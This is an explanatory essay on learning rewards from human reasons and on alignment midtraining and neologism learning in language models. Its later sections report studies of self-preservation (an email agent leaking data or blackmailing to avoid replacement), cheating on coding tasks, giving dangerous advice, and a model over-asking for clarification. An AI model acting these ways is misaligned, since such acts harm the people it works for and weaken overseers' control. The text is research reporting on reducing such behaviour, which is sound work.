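The robot can also name the feature it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot first uses its owner's demonstrations to sort its features into those she controlled well, those she neglected and those that don't matter for the task. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its estimates for the neglected features and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It then picks comparisons by information gain, and these mostly concern the neglected features. Before each comparison, it can tell her that it is unsure about, say, distance from the person, and ask her to concentrate on that.

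In simulation, correcting the robot's starting beliefs in this way improved its behaviour by 13% on average after five questions, compared with the standard method. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped significantly, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. With explanations, people found the questions easier and reported less workload. But the researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so the study doesn't include the mistakes it would make in identifying them itself.

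An owner who follows the instruction to concentrate on one feature, such as a path's distance from the person, reveals nothing about how she would trade that distance against keeping the cup low. In the simulations where she had neglected a single feature, the robot with explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the weight on that feature kept growing at the expense of the others. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without help. The researchers suggest widening the instruction as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this.

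### What people leave out

What a person leaves out when explaining a choice can also be informative. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this idea, using the example of a mushroom picker who prefers one mushroom to another and mentions its colour and shape. She doesn't mention weight, so the method infers that weight didn't affect her choice and that she would have chosen the same mushroom if the two had swapped weights.

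This turns one answer into several. Suppose an owner prefers one of two deliveries and says this is because the cup stays away from the laptop. If the deliveries also differ in four features she didn't mention, the learner can swap any combination of the four between them. This gives 2⁴ = 16 comparisons with the same answer, 15 of them new. The method also has people say which option they prefer on each feature alone, such as which mushroom has the better colour, and the learner trains on those answers together with the overall choices.

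In simulations with six mushroom features, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than using comparisons alone. Each of its two parts also helped on its own. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected, since the person then leaves the most features unmentioned. The method also did better than comparisons alone on a flight-booking task, where people had described their preferences in their own words and GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features.

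The inference can go wrong if people mention only their main reason. Suppose distance from the laptop adds 1 to the difference in reward between two deliveries, and height, cup angle and distance from the person add 0.5 each. The owner names only the laptop. If the learner swaps the other three features, the difference becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. She would now choose the same delivery only 38% of the time, but the learner still records that she prefers it. Peng and colleagues reduce the risk by swapping only values that appear in the pair she judged, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters. Asking for every reason that influenced her would reduce the risk further.

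Peng and colleagues also tested the method with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. People who compared every feature without describing what mattered took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms, and they found it harder and more frustrating. Those who compared features and also described what mattered showed no significant increase in time or frustration, which is strange because they had more to do. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real increase. The participants also worked from scoring rules that the researchers gave them, so nobody had to work out the reasons for their own preferences.

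In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion from what people choose to say. Their robot shows a person a single path, and she says how to change it, for example "move farther from the stove". The robot infers that she would prefer the changed path, and that this change matters more to her than others she could have asked for, such as moving faster. In simulation, using both inferences worked better than using either alone.

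Ten people tried this on a real robot arm that had to fetch a spoon without hitting a pan. Their ratings were 23.9% higher on average than for ordinary comparisons. They also took 11.3% less time per question, typing their answers but watching one path instead of two. However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient.

### Deciding which concepts to label

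A developer training a reward model for a chatbot faces the same problem on a larger scale. With ten concepts and tens of thousands of answer pairs, having people label every pair for every concept would cost too much. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) use the model to select which labels to collect.

The reward model scores each answer on ten concepts, such as honesty, safety and readability, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the scores. The weights depend on the user's question, so correctness can count for more in a question about history than in a request for a poem. Each label records which of two answers is better on one concept. In each round, the model selects for labeling the combinations of answer pair and concept with the highest expected information gain.

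For example, suppose two versions of the model fit the labels so far equally well, and both give a 50% chance that answer A is the more honest one. The label is hard to predict, but it wouldn't help to decide between the versions, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. On another pair, one version gives answer A a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. The average prediction is again 50%, but each version alone has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The model should request the second label. (The formula in the paper subtracts these terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain negative or zero.)

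The model learned the concepts faster with labels chosen this way than with randomly chosen labels. Requesting labels where the predicted concept scores were most uncertain did not help significantly. But the model's preference predictions were about equally accurate whichever method was used to choose labels.

This result counts against a simple argument for concept-first learning, that better concepts lead to better predictions of what people want. The experiment should have favoured that argument, because Laguna and colleagues calculated the preference labels directly from the ten concept scores, so no relevant concept was missing. Perhaps the model could already predict the weighted sum well even though it confused concepts that tend to occur together, or even though its scores contained information about things other than the concepts they were meant to measure. In either case, the extra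 concept labels made the model easier to inspect but no better at choosing between answers. GPT-4o supplied all the concept labels, so the experiment also doesn't show how well the method works with human labels, which are less consistent.

The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced Llama 2, the language model that processes the answers, with the newer Llama 3. The concepts were already easy to extract from Llama 3's internal representation, and additional labels brought little or no improvement. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 was trained on the test data. It may also have represented these concepts better to begin with, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. If the second explanation is right, developers using current models will need fewer concept labels of this kind.

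### Training on reasons

In 2026, several groups trained reward models on reasons instead of separate concept labels. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used the simplest form, a fixed list of tags such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". People compared 350 pairs of paths taken by a simulated off-road vehicle and tagged their reasons for each choice. One network learned to predict both the choices and the tags, and the researchers used its reward to train the vehicle.

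They also tried regularisation, which penalises rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next. It requires no extra answers. The table shows how often the vehicle reached its goal without a collision, and how often three annotators preferred its paths in a blind comparison. The learned reward had a weight of either 0.1 or 0.2 in the vehicle's training.

| What the reward model learned from | Success (0.1) | Preferred (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Preferred (0.2) |
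|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons clearly improved on choices alone, but regularisation did at least as well on these measures and required nothing more from people. Using reasons and regularisation together kept the vehicle farthest from obstacles. With so few comparisons, the reasons may have helped partly by steadying the network's training, as regularisation does.

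Reasons should matter more when choices fit two explanations equally well. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* with a simulated robot that had two tasks, picking up the larger of two cubes and placing the larger cube somewhere. During training, the larger cube was always red in the first task and always blue in the second. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked whether the reward model still preferred the larger cube.

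Every comparison came with the same reason, that the cube was larger. A language model turned this reason into a direction in the space that the reward model uses to represent paths. The new method splits each path's representation into a part along this direction and a remainder. It requires the first part to predict the choice and penalises any difference in the remainder. As a baseline, the researchers adapted pragmatic feature preferences by adding a separate score for how well each path fits the stated reason, but they did not restrict what else could explain the choice.

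| Training on both tasks | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 60% | 82% |
| Reasons as an additional score | 62% | 80% |
| Reasons required to explain the choice | 82% | 94% |

Reasons therefore helped only when the training stopped other features from explaining the choice. The new method still reached 78% on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, so a person wouldn't have to explain every choice.

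The second task probably mattered a lot. A network that has only seen large red cubes can take "larger" to mean red and still fit its training data perfectly. The large blue cubes rule this out, because the same word has to fit both tasks. Hwang and colleagues generated all the reasons automatically, and acknowledge that real ones may be less reliable.

### Right answers with bad reasons

Many reward models for chatbots now write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Training usually rewards them for choosing correctly, regardless of the critique's quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in leading models 20 to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. Some critiques contained errors, and others focused on trivial points and missed the real problem. The same models rarely reached the right answer to a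 mathematics problem by bad reasoning, but a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave the model an additional reward only when it chose the right answer and its critique made the same main points as one written by a person. Because few data sets contain human critiques, they trained a second model to predict the additional reward for data without them.

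The smaller of the two models rose in average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4% over seven sets of test questions. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven individual results average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when the researchers used the reward models to train chatbots. On average, four AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the critique-based reward in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%, and the rest were ties. So learning the right reasons improved the chatbot's behaviour here, although it only slightly improved the reward model's accuracy.

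These methods all assume that people know why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People didn't notice the switch in 91% of these trials. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer, while others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice.

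Wu also recalls an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings, and almost four times as many picked the rightmost pair as the leftmost. When explaining their choice, none of them mentioned position, and they cited differences that didn't exist.

The swapped answers don't show that people's reasons are usually wrong when nobody deceives them, and the participants may not have cared much about the answers they were judging. An owner worried about her laptop probably knows it. But a false reason could do more damage than no reason, particularly in a method that requires the stated reason to explain the choice. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping both options visible while they ask for the reason, and by testing the reasons on choices they have held back, as they can with concept labels.

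### Reasons outside the list

Feature queries work only if the relevant feature is on the list and the person understands what it means. Suppose the robot's list contains only distance from the laptop and cup angle, but its owner cares only about height. She prefers the lower of two deliveries, which also stays slightly farther from the laptop, by 0.2. The cup angle is the same in both. When the robot asks which feature made the difference, she names distance from the laptop, because it is the only listed feature that differs between the two deliveries.

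Suppose the robot again started with two equally likely sets of weights for distance and angle, 2 and 1 or 1 and 2. Her choice and her reason together raise the probability of the first set, which puts more weight on distance, from 50% to 54%. Ten such answers raise it to 85%, even though she doesn't care about either feature. If she said "I don't know" instead of giving a reason, the error would be smaller, but the robot would still learn from her choice. Basu and colleagues also interpret "I don't know" as a sign that the known features contribute about equally, not that a feature is missing.

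Adding "none of these" as a possible answer would be more useful. If an owner gives it repeatedly, the robot has good evidence that its list is incomplete and could then ask her for feature traces. That answer is a more direct signal than an unusually strong push on the robot's arm, which may just be clumsy.

Written reasons let people mention concepts that nobody listed, but the learner may not be able to use those concepts. In the flight-booking task, GPT-4 could only match descriptions to eight listed features, so a remark about legroom would have had no effect. Hirota and colleagues report that their robot can interpret remarks only about objects from its earlier training. The method that uses a sentence as a direction is more flexible, because the language model has some representation of almost any phrase, but the network still has to learn from examples which paths the phrase describes.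 If an owner writes that the cup went over her seedlings, an engineer can see which feature to add, but somebody still has to show the robot where the seedlings are and how close is too close.

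## Teaching a language model principles or words before behaviour

A language model learns from ordinary text, so a developer can train it on documents that explain what it should value and why, instead of attaching reasons to individual choices. Researchers call this stage midtraining. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and before fine-tuning on examples of behaviour. Several groups tried it in 2026, and the results ranged from large improvements to almost none.

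### Explaining the examples in advance

Some AI companies publish a document describing how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. The usual way to teach it is to fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant follows it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step before this fine-tuning. They generated a large and varied set of documents discussing the spec and trained the model to predict their text, as in pretraining.

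Their simplest experiment used cheese. Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer affordable things, but has only chats in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The chats leave the assistant's motive open, because they fit a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or just a taste for certain cheeses.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for America. They midtrained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability spec came to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, though neither the chats nor the test questions had connected these areas with cheese. The other copy agreed more with pro-American positions on economics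 and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not on the chats showed weaker versions of the same values.

That last comparison matters because a model that trains on many pro-American documents may become more pro-American whatever comes next. The documents would then be teaching the value directly, not changing what the model learns from the chats. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two effects:

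extra effect of combining = both − chats only − documents only + neither

Suppose a model prefers the cheaper item 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with the chats alone, 55% with the documents alone and 75% with both. The separate gains of 5 points from the chats and 15 from the documents would add up to a rate of only 60%. The remaining 15 points come from combining them.

Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, making twelve tests. The extra effect was clearly positive in six, barely significant in a seventh and not significant in the other five. For Llama, the model in the original experiment, the effect was clear for America and absent for affordability. Three of the models trained on the pro-American documents were more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues trained each model only once per condition, rather than four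 times as in the original, and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. Even so, their results suggest that documents can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but don't do so reliably.

### A model that may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In this test, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only conversations with one question and one answer. None involved reading emails or taking actions, so the model had to apply the principles in a very different setting.

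The comparison method was to fine-tune the model on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning, without midtraining. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action, and also gives the results Baines and colleagues got when they retested the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
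| None of the new training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Li and colleagues report that neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to matching the two combined. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, however, fine-tuning with reasoning produced most of the improvement without any midtraining, and adding the midtraining documents improved the result by only three points in the retest.

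Midtraining also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data the models needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples contained no reasoning, and about 10 times fewer when they did. A factor of 60 is nearly the largest the experiment could have found, because the largest fine-tuning set was 64 times the size of the smallest.

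These figures don't include the documents, which a language model writes. Producing them takes computing time rather than human effort, but a developer with plenty of good examples may not need them. With the largest amounts of data, Qwen3 fine-tuned with reasoning did as well as Qwen3 with midtraining, and both took almost no harmful actions. A harder test might still show a difference between them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining might add little for a developer who does a lot of reasoning training, as the leading companies do.

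The method was also used to compare three versions of a spec that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules of the same total length as the reasons. Both additions made the models behave better. The reasons worked better in one respect, because models given them were less likely to reinterpret a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the reasons. A rule without a reason doesn't specify its purpose, so a model can follow its wording while serving the wrong purpose.

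### Stories that made little difference

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported much weaker effects. The study tested self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that a model trained on many stories about AI systems turning against people may come to behave like those systems. The evidence for this idea came from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about good and bad AI behaviour.

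OpenAI's researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. They midtrained the first on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI system faces a temptation and acts well. They midtrained the second on the same amount of text in which the system acts badly, and did not midtrain the third. The documents came from Tice and colleagues and included news articles, lectures and film plots. All three versions then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

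On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the stories, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad behaviour mostly did equally well, and both did at least as well as the version without midtraining. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the version trained on bad behaviour did best. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, all three had about the same average score.

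OpenAI suggests that both sets of stories may have made alignment failures more salient to the model, which would explain why the bad examples sometimes helped. If so, the model learned about the issue of alignment from them without learning which behaviour to prefer.

### Why the results differ

Two other companies tried methods closer to that of Li and colleagues. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained Claude models on documents about the company's constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. In a test like the email scenario, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic then trained a small Claude model further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards for good ones. The benefit of the documents remained, and the model continued to improve.

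An interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a similar attempt on Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. The researchers listed the traits they wanted, midtrained the model on generated documents about a world in which Gemini has those traits, and fine-tuned it on chats that show them. The chats improved behaviour on every safety test. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the chats, but were much harder to get right. For weeks, midtraining produced no benefit and often severely damaged the model's other abilities, though these were mostly intact in the final versions. The researchers think it helped to midtrain a model that had only been pretrained, because midtraining a finished chatbot could make it forget how to use tools, but they didn't test each change separately.

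| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Conversations that follow the spec | Large, except where reasoning examples already did most of the work |
| OpenAI | Stories of AI systems acting well or badly | Mathematics, coding and question answering | Little outside questions resembling the stories |
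| Kutasov and colleagues | Anthropic's constitution and stories about good AI characters | General chats, then rewards for avoiding harm | Large and lasting |
| Google DeepMind | Accounts of Gemini showing listed traits | Chats that show the traits, mixed with ordinary ones | Helpful on most tests |

The difference may come from the later training. In the three more successful studies, that training supported the values in the documents, whereas OpenAI's was about something else. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to see the effect of the documents alone. Li and colleagues report that documents alone do much less than documents followed by matching examples. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about eight times as much as Li and colleagues.

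But the documents also differed. OpenAI's were stories about many AI systems in many situations. They explained each system's choices but didn't set out one body of principles for the model itself. The models differed as well, so comparing the four studies can't show which difference matters most.

Baines and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the documents and kept the later training the same. In their invented setting, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, under which each voyage goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest that year. They midtrained another on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. In later tests where the two rules conflicted,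 the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the price documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that went against the documents. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. The conflicting examples contained at most about 80,000 tokens, compared with 190 million in the documents.

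The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the conflicting 2% gave the model evidence about which to follow. Similarly, a robot should learn more from a few high deliveries straight across the laptop than from a thousand low ones around it. This is a concern because real training data contains mistakes, and a developer can't be sure that fewer than 2% of the examples reward the wrong motive.

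Midtraining gave more protection in the email test. When Baines and colleagues reversed the behaviour in 2% of the fine-tuning examples, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, compared with 65% without it. When they reversed it in 20% of the examples, the rate with midtraining returned to 67%, where it had started.

### Stating a principle and acting on it

After the 2% of conflicting examples, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter's rules in ordinary conversation about as often as before. Its answers also still expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed any change.

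Google DeepMind's researchers found the same gap during development. They asked the model open questions, such as what three important values are, and scored how well its answers matched their list of traits. Midtraining raised these scores far more than the chats did. But the early midtrained models named the traits well before they reliably showed them in conversation.

The gap can appear within a single answer. Baines and colleagues trained another model on the crew assignments by reinforcement learning and let it reason in writing before answering. The midtrained model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, but still picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

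Kutasov and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that the experimental models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. They take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the constitution and were not just reciting it. But the models had trained on different numbers of documents, and training on more documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately. They also found that a model's answers fitted the constitution better when it was asked what Claude thinks than when it was asked "what do you think". The model had learned facts about a character called Claude without fully applying them to itself.

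A newly taught feature does not affect what a robot does while the feature's weight is still zero. Similarly, a language model needs examples of behaviour to connect what it learned from documents to what it does, and the documents affect how widely that connection applies.

Even then, it may not extend to principles that the examples leave out. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed only five of the charter's seven clauses. All the models learned those five, with or without the documents. For the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, while a smaller model managed 37% and 26%. Part of that improvement came from worked cases in the documents, since it shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions of the same length.

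Developers can also put the reasons into the examples. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which an assistant turns down an opportunity to do harm. The rate of harmful actions in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of examples in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma worked as well as a set 28 times the size that resembled the test. The model learned the reasons and the behaviour in the same stage. The researchers' impression is that explaining principles and demonstrating behaviour work best together, which supports including the reasons but is little evidence about when to teach them.

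### Whether the documents teach concepts

Midtraining resembles concept-first learning in its order, but most of these documents don't teach a new distinction. Llama must already have learned which goods are cheap, because it was tested on items in fields that didn't come up in the cheese chats. The documents gave affordability as the reason for the cheese preferences. Qwen already had the concepts of blackmail, shutdown and judgement, and the spec added an argument linking them. The owner of a robot with a good language model does something similar when she tells it she is worried about electronic devices before showing it a delivery.

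The researchers still had to choose the concept, and describing it in documents could distort it. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each of their examples was reasonable, but nearly every request in the data was unclear, so the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" To learn the distinction between clear and unclear requests, it also needed examples of clear requests with direct answers, just as a robot needs positions far from the laptop to learn what "near" excludes. The researchers later mixed ordinary chats into the training data, which reduced problems of this kind.

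Baines and colleagues tried to teach unfamiliar material through documents. They invented a programming language, Python 4, with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons and putting a minus sign before an item's position to exclude it from a list. After midtraining, they fine-tuned models on programs that used four of the rules, then tested them on those four and four others.

During fine-tuning, the largest model's use of the four demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. The model had therefore learned a good deal about the new language from documents alone, although some of the language's rules resemble ordinary Python. It then lost some of that knowledge while being fine-tuned on the demonstrated rules. An owner who teaches a robot several concepts before collecting preferences would risk a similar loss if her later examples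 involved only some of the concepts and the training could still change the others. A robot that freezes each feature after learning it avoids this risk, but cannot improve the feature later.

### Adding one word to the vocabulary

Neologism learning comes closer to teaching a single concept. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a neologism, or newly invented word, to a language model and train only that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

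A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers add an embedding for the new word and set its initial numbers to those of an unrelated word, such as "single". They then collect questions and add a request to each, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. They pair each question with one answer that fits the intended concept and one that the model would normally give. Training adjusts the new embedding to make the fitting answers more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the normal ones. No one defines the word, so the model has to learn its meaning from the answers, much as a robot learns a feature from traces.

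Hewitt and colleagues taught seven concepts to a small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 2,100 examples each. They measured success by how far the new word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples:

gap closed = (result with the word − normal result) ÷ (training examples − normal result)

For example, the model normally wrote about 43 sentences per answer, while the training answers for the one-sentence concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, reducing answers to about two sentences.

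The researchers also asked the model what each new word meant. They had a stronger model summarise its replies as a plain-English instruction, then tested whether that instruction had the same effect as the word. They ran the same test on synonyms the model suggested.

| Concept | Gap closed by the new word | By the description | By the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
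| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A figure above 100% means the model went further than the training examples. The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The descriptions worked nearly as well on average, so the model could often describe what it had learned without being trained to. People can therefore inspect a taught concept by asking the model what the word means and then testing the answer, which they can't do with a robot's unlabelled feature.

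The test is necessary because some of the explanations made no sense to people. The model offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, also gave much shorter answers when asked for this. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A person who saw "lack" given as a synonym would probably conclude that the training had failed.

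### What a new word can and can't add

Since the rest of the network stays frozen, a new embedding can only use abilities the network already has. If the model couldn't distinguish a flattering answer from a neutral one, no embedding would make it flatter people on request. Neologism learning therefore names a distinction the model can already draw, or a combination of several. In that respect it is more like selecting a feature than teaching one with traces.

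English already has a name for most of the seven concepts. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on another small model, Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and an instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to young children, the instruction did better, closing 86% of the gap compared with 69% for the new word.

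Park and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same answers with a common method that takes little compute. Fine-tuning changed about 3.4 million numbers and the new word needed only 4,096, but the word did better on both concepts. The comparison probably understates what fine-tuning can do, because the researchers hadn't tuned its settings and the fine-tuned model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Whatever the settings, the word also has the advantage that the model behaves normally when nobody uses it, while a fine-tuned model always answers in the new way.

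A new word is most useful when no existing word expresses the concept. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a word for answers that a stronger model would consider more probable than a reference answer. English has no word for such answers. Gemma produced them 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

Taught concepts would be more useful if a model could combine them as freely as people combine words, but results so far are mixed. When Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together and asked for answers that were short, contained more numbers and were more probable under the stronger model, the words did better overall than examples in the prompt. But 47% of the answers contained more numbers, compared with 97% when the researchers asked for that alone. Park and colleagues trained their two words separately, and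 asking for both at once reduced the share of the gap closed for child-friendly answers from 69% to 23%.

### Teaching a word, then using it in training

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They used documents to give a new word its meaning, then relied on that meaning in fine-tuning. They were trying to solve a problem with example answers that have both a quality the developer wants, such as being in German, and one the developer doesn't want, such as giving dangerous advice. Fine-tuning on such answers normally teaches the model both.

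During training, an existing remedy called inoculation prompting adds a plain instruction to give dangerous advice. The model then tends to connect the bad advice with the instruction, and gives less of it once the instruction is removed. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the instruction with a new word for a special "quarantine" mode. The model can't use this word to explain the bad advice unless it has already learned what the word means. They therefore midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that behave badly in this mode and well outside it.

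After fine-tuning, the researchers tested the model without the word. It gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had never trained on the documents. In tests of other kinds of bad behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model trained on the documents still picked up harmless qualities, such as writing in German. Because both models had the same prompts in fine-tuning, the difference in bad behaviour must come mainly from what the documents taught about the word. This is one of the clearest cases in which teaching a concept first changed what a language model learned from later examples.

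The benefit didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and some of the bad behaviour came back when prompts resembled the ones used in training. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, taught a similar word by neologism learning instead, with extra questions about its meaning. The word helped with some kinds of unwanted behaviour but not others.

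Ordinary inoculation prompting, which uses plain English, also worked better than O'Brien and colleagues' new word. The model gave less dangerous advice, did about as well on other kinds of bad behaviour and kept more of the harmless qualities. It already had a concept of dangerous advice, so a two-sentence instruction in 64 different wordings was enough without the 300 million tokens of documents.
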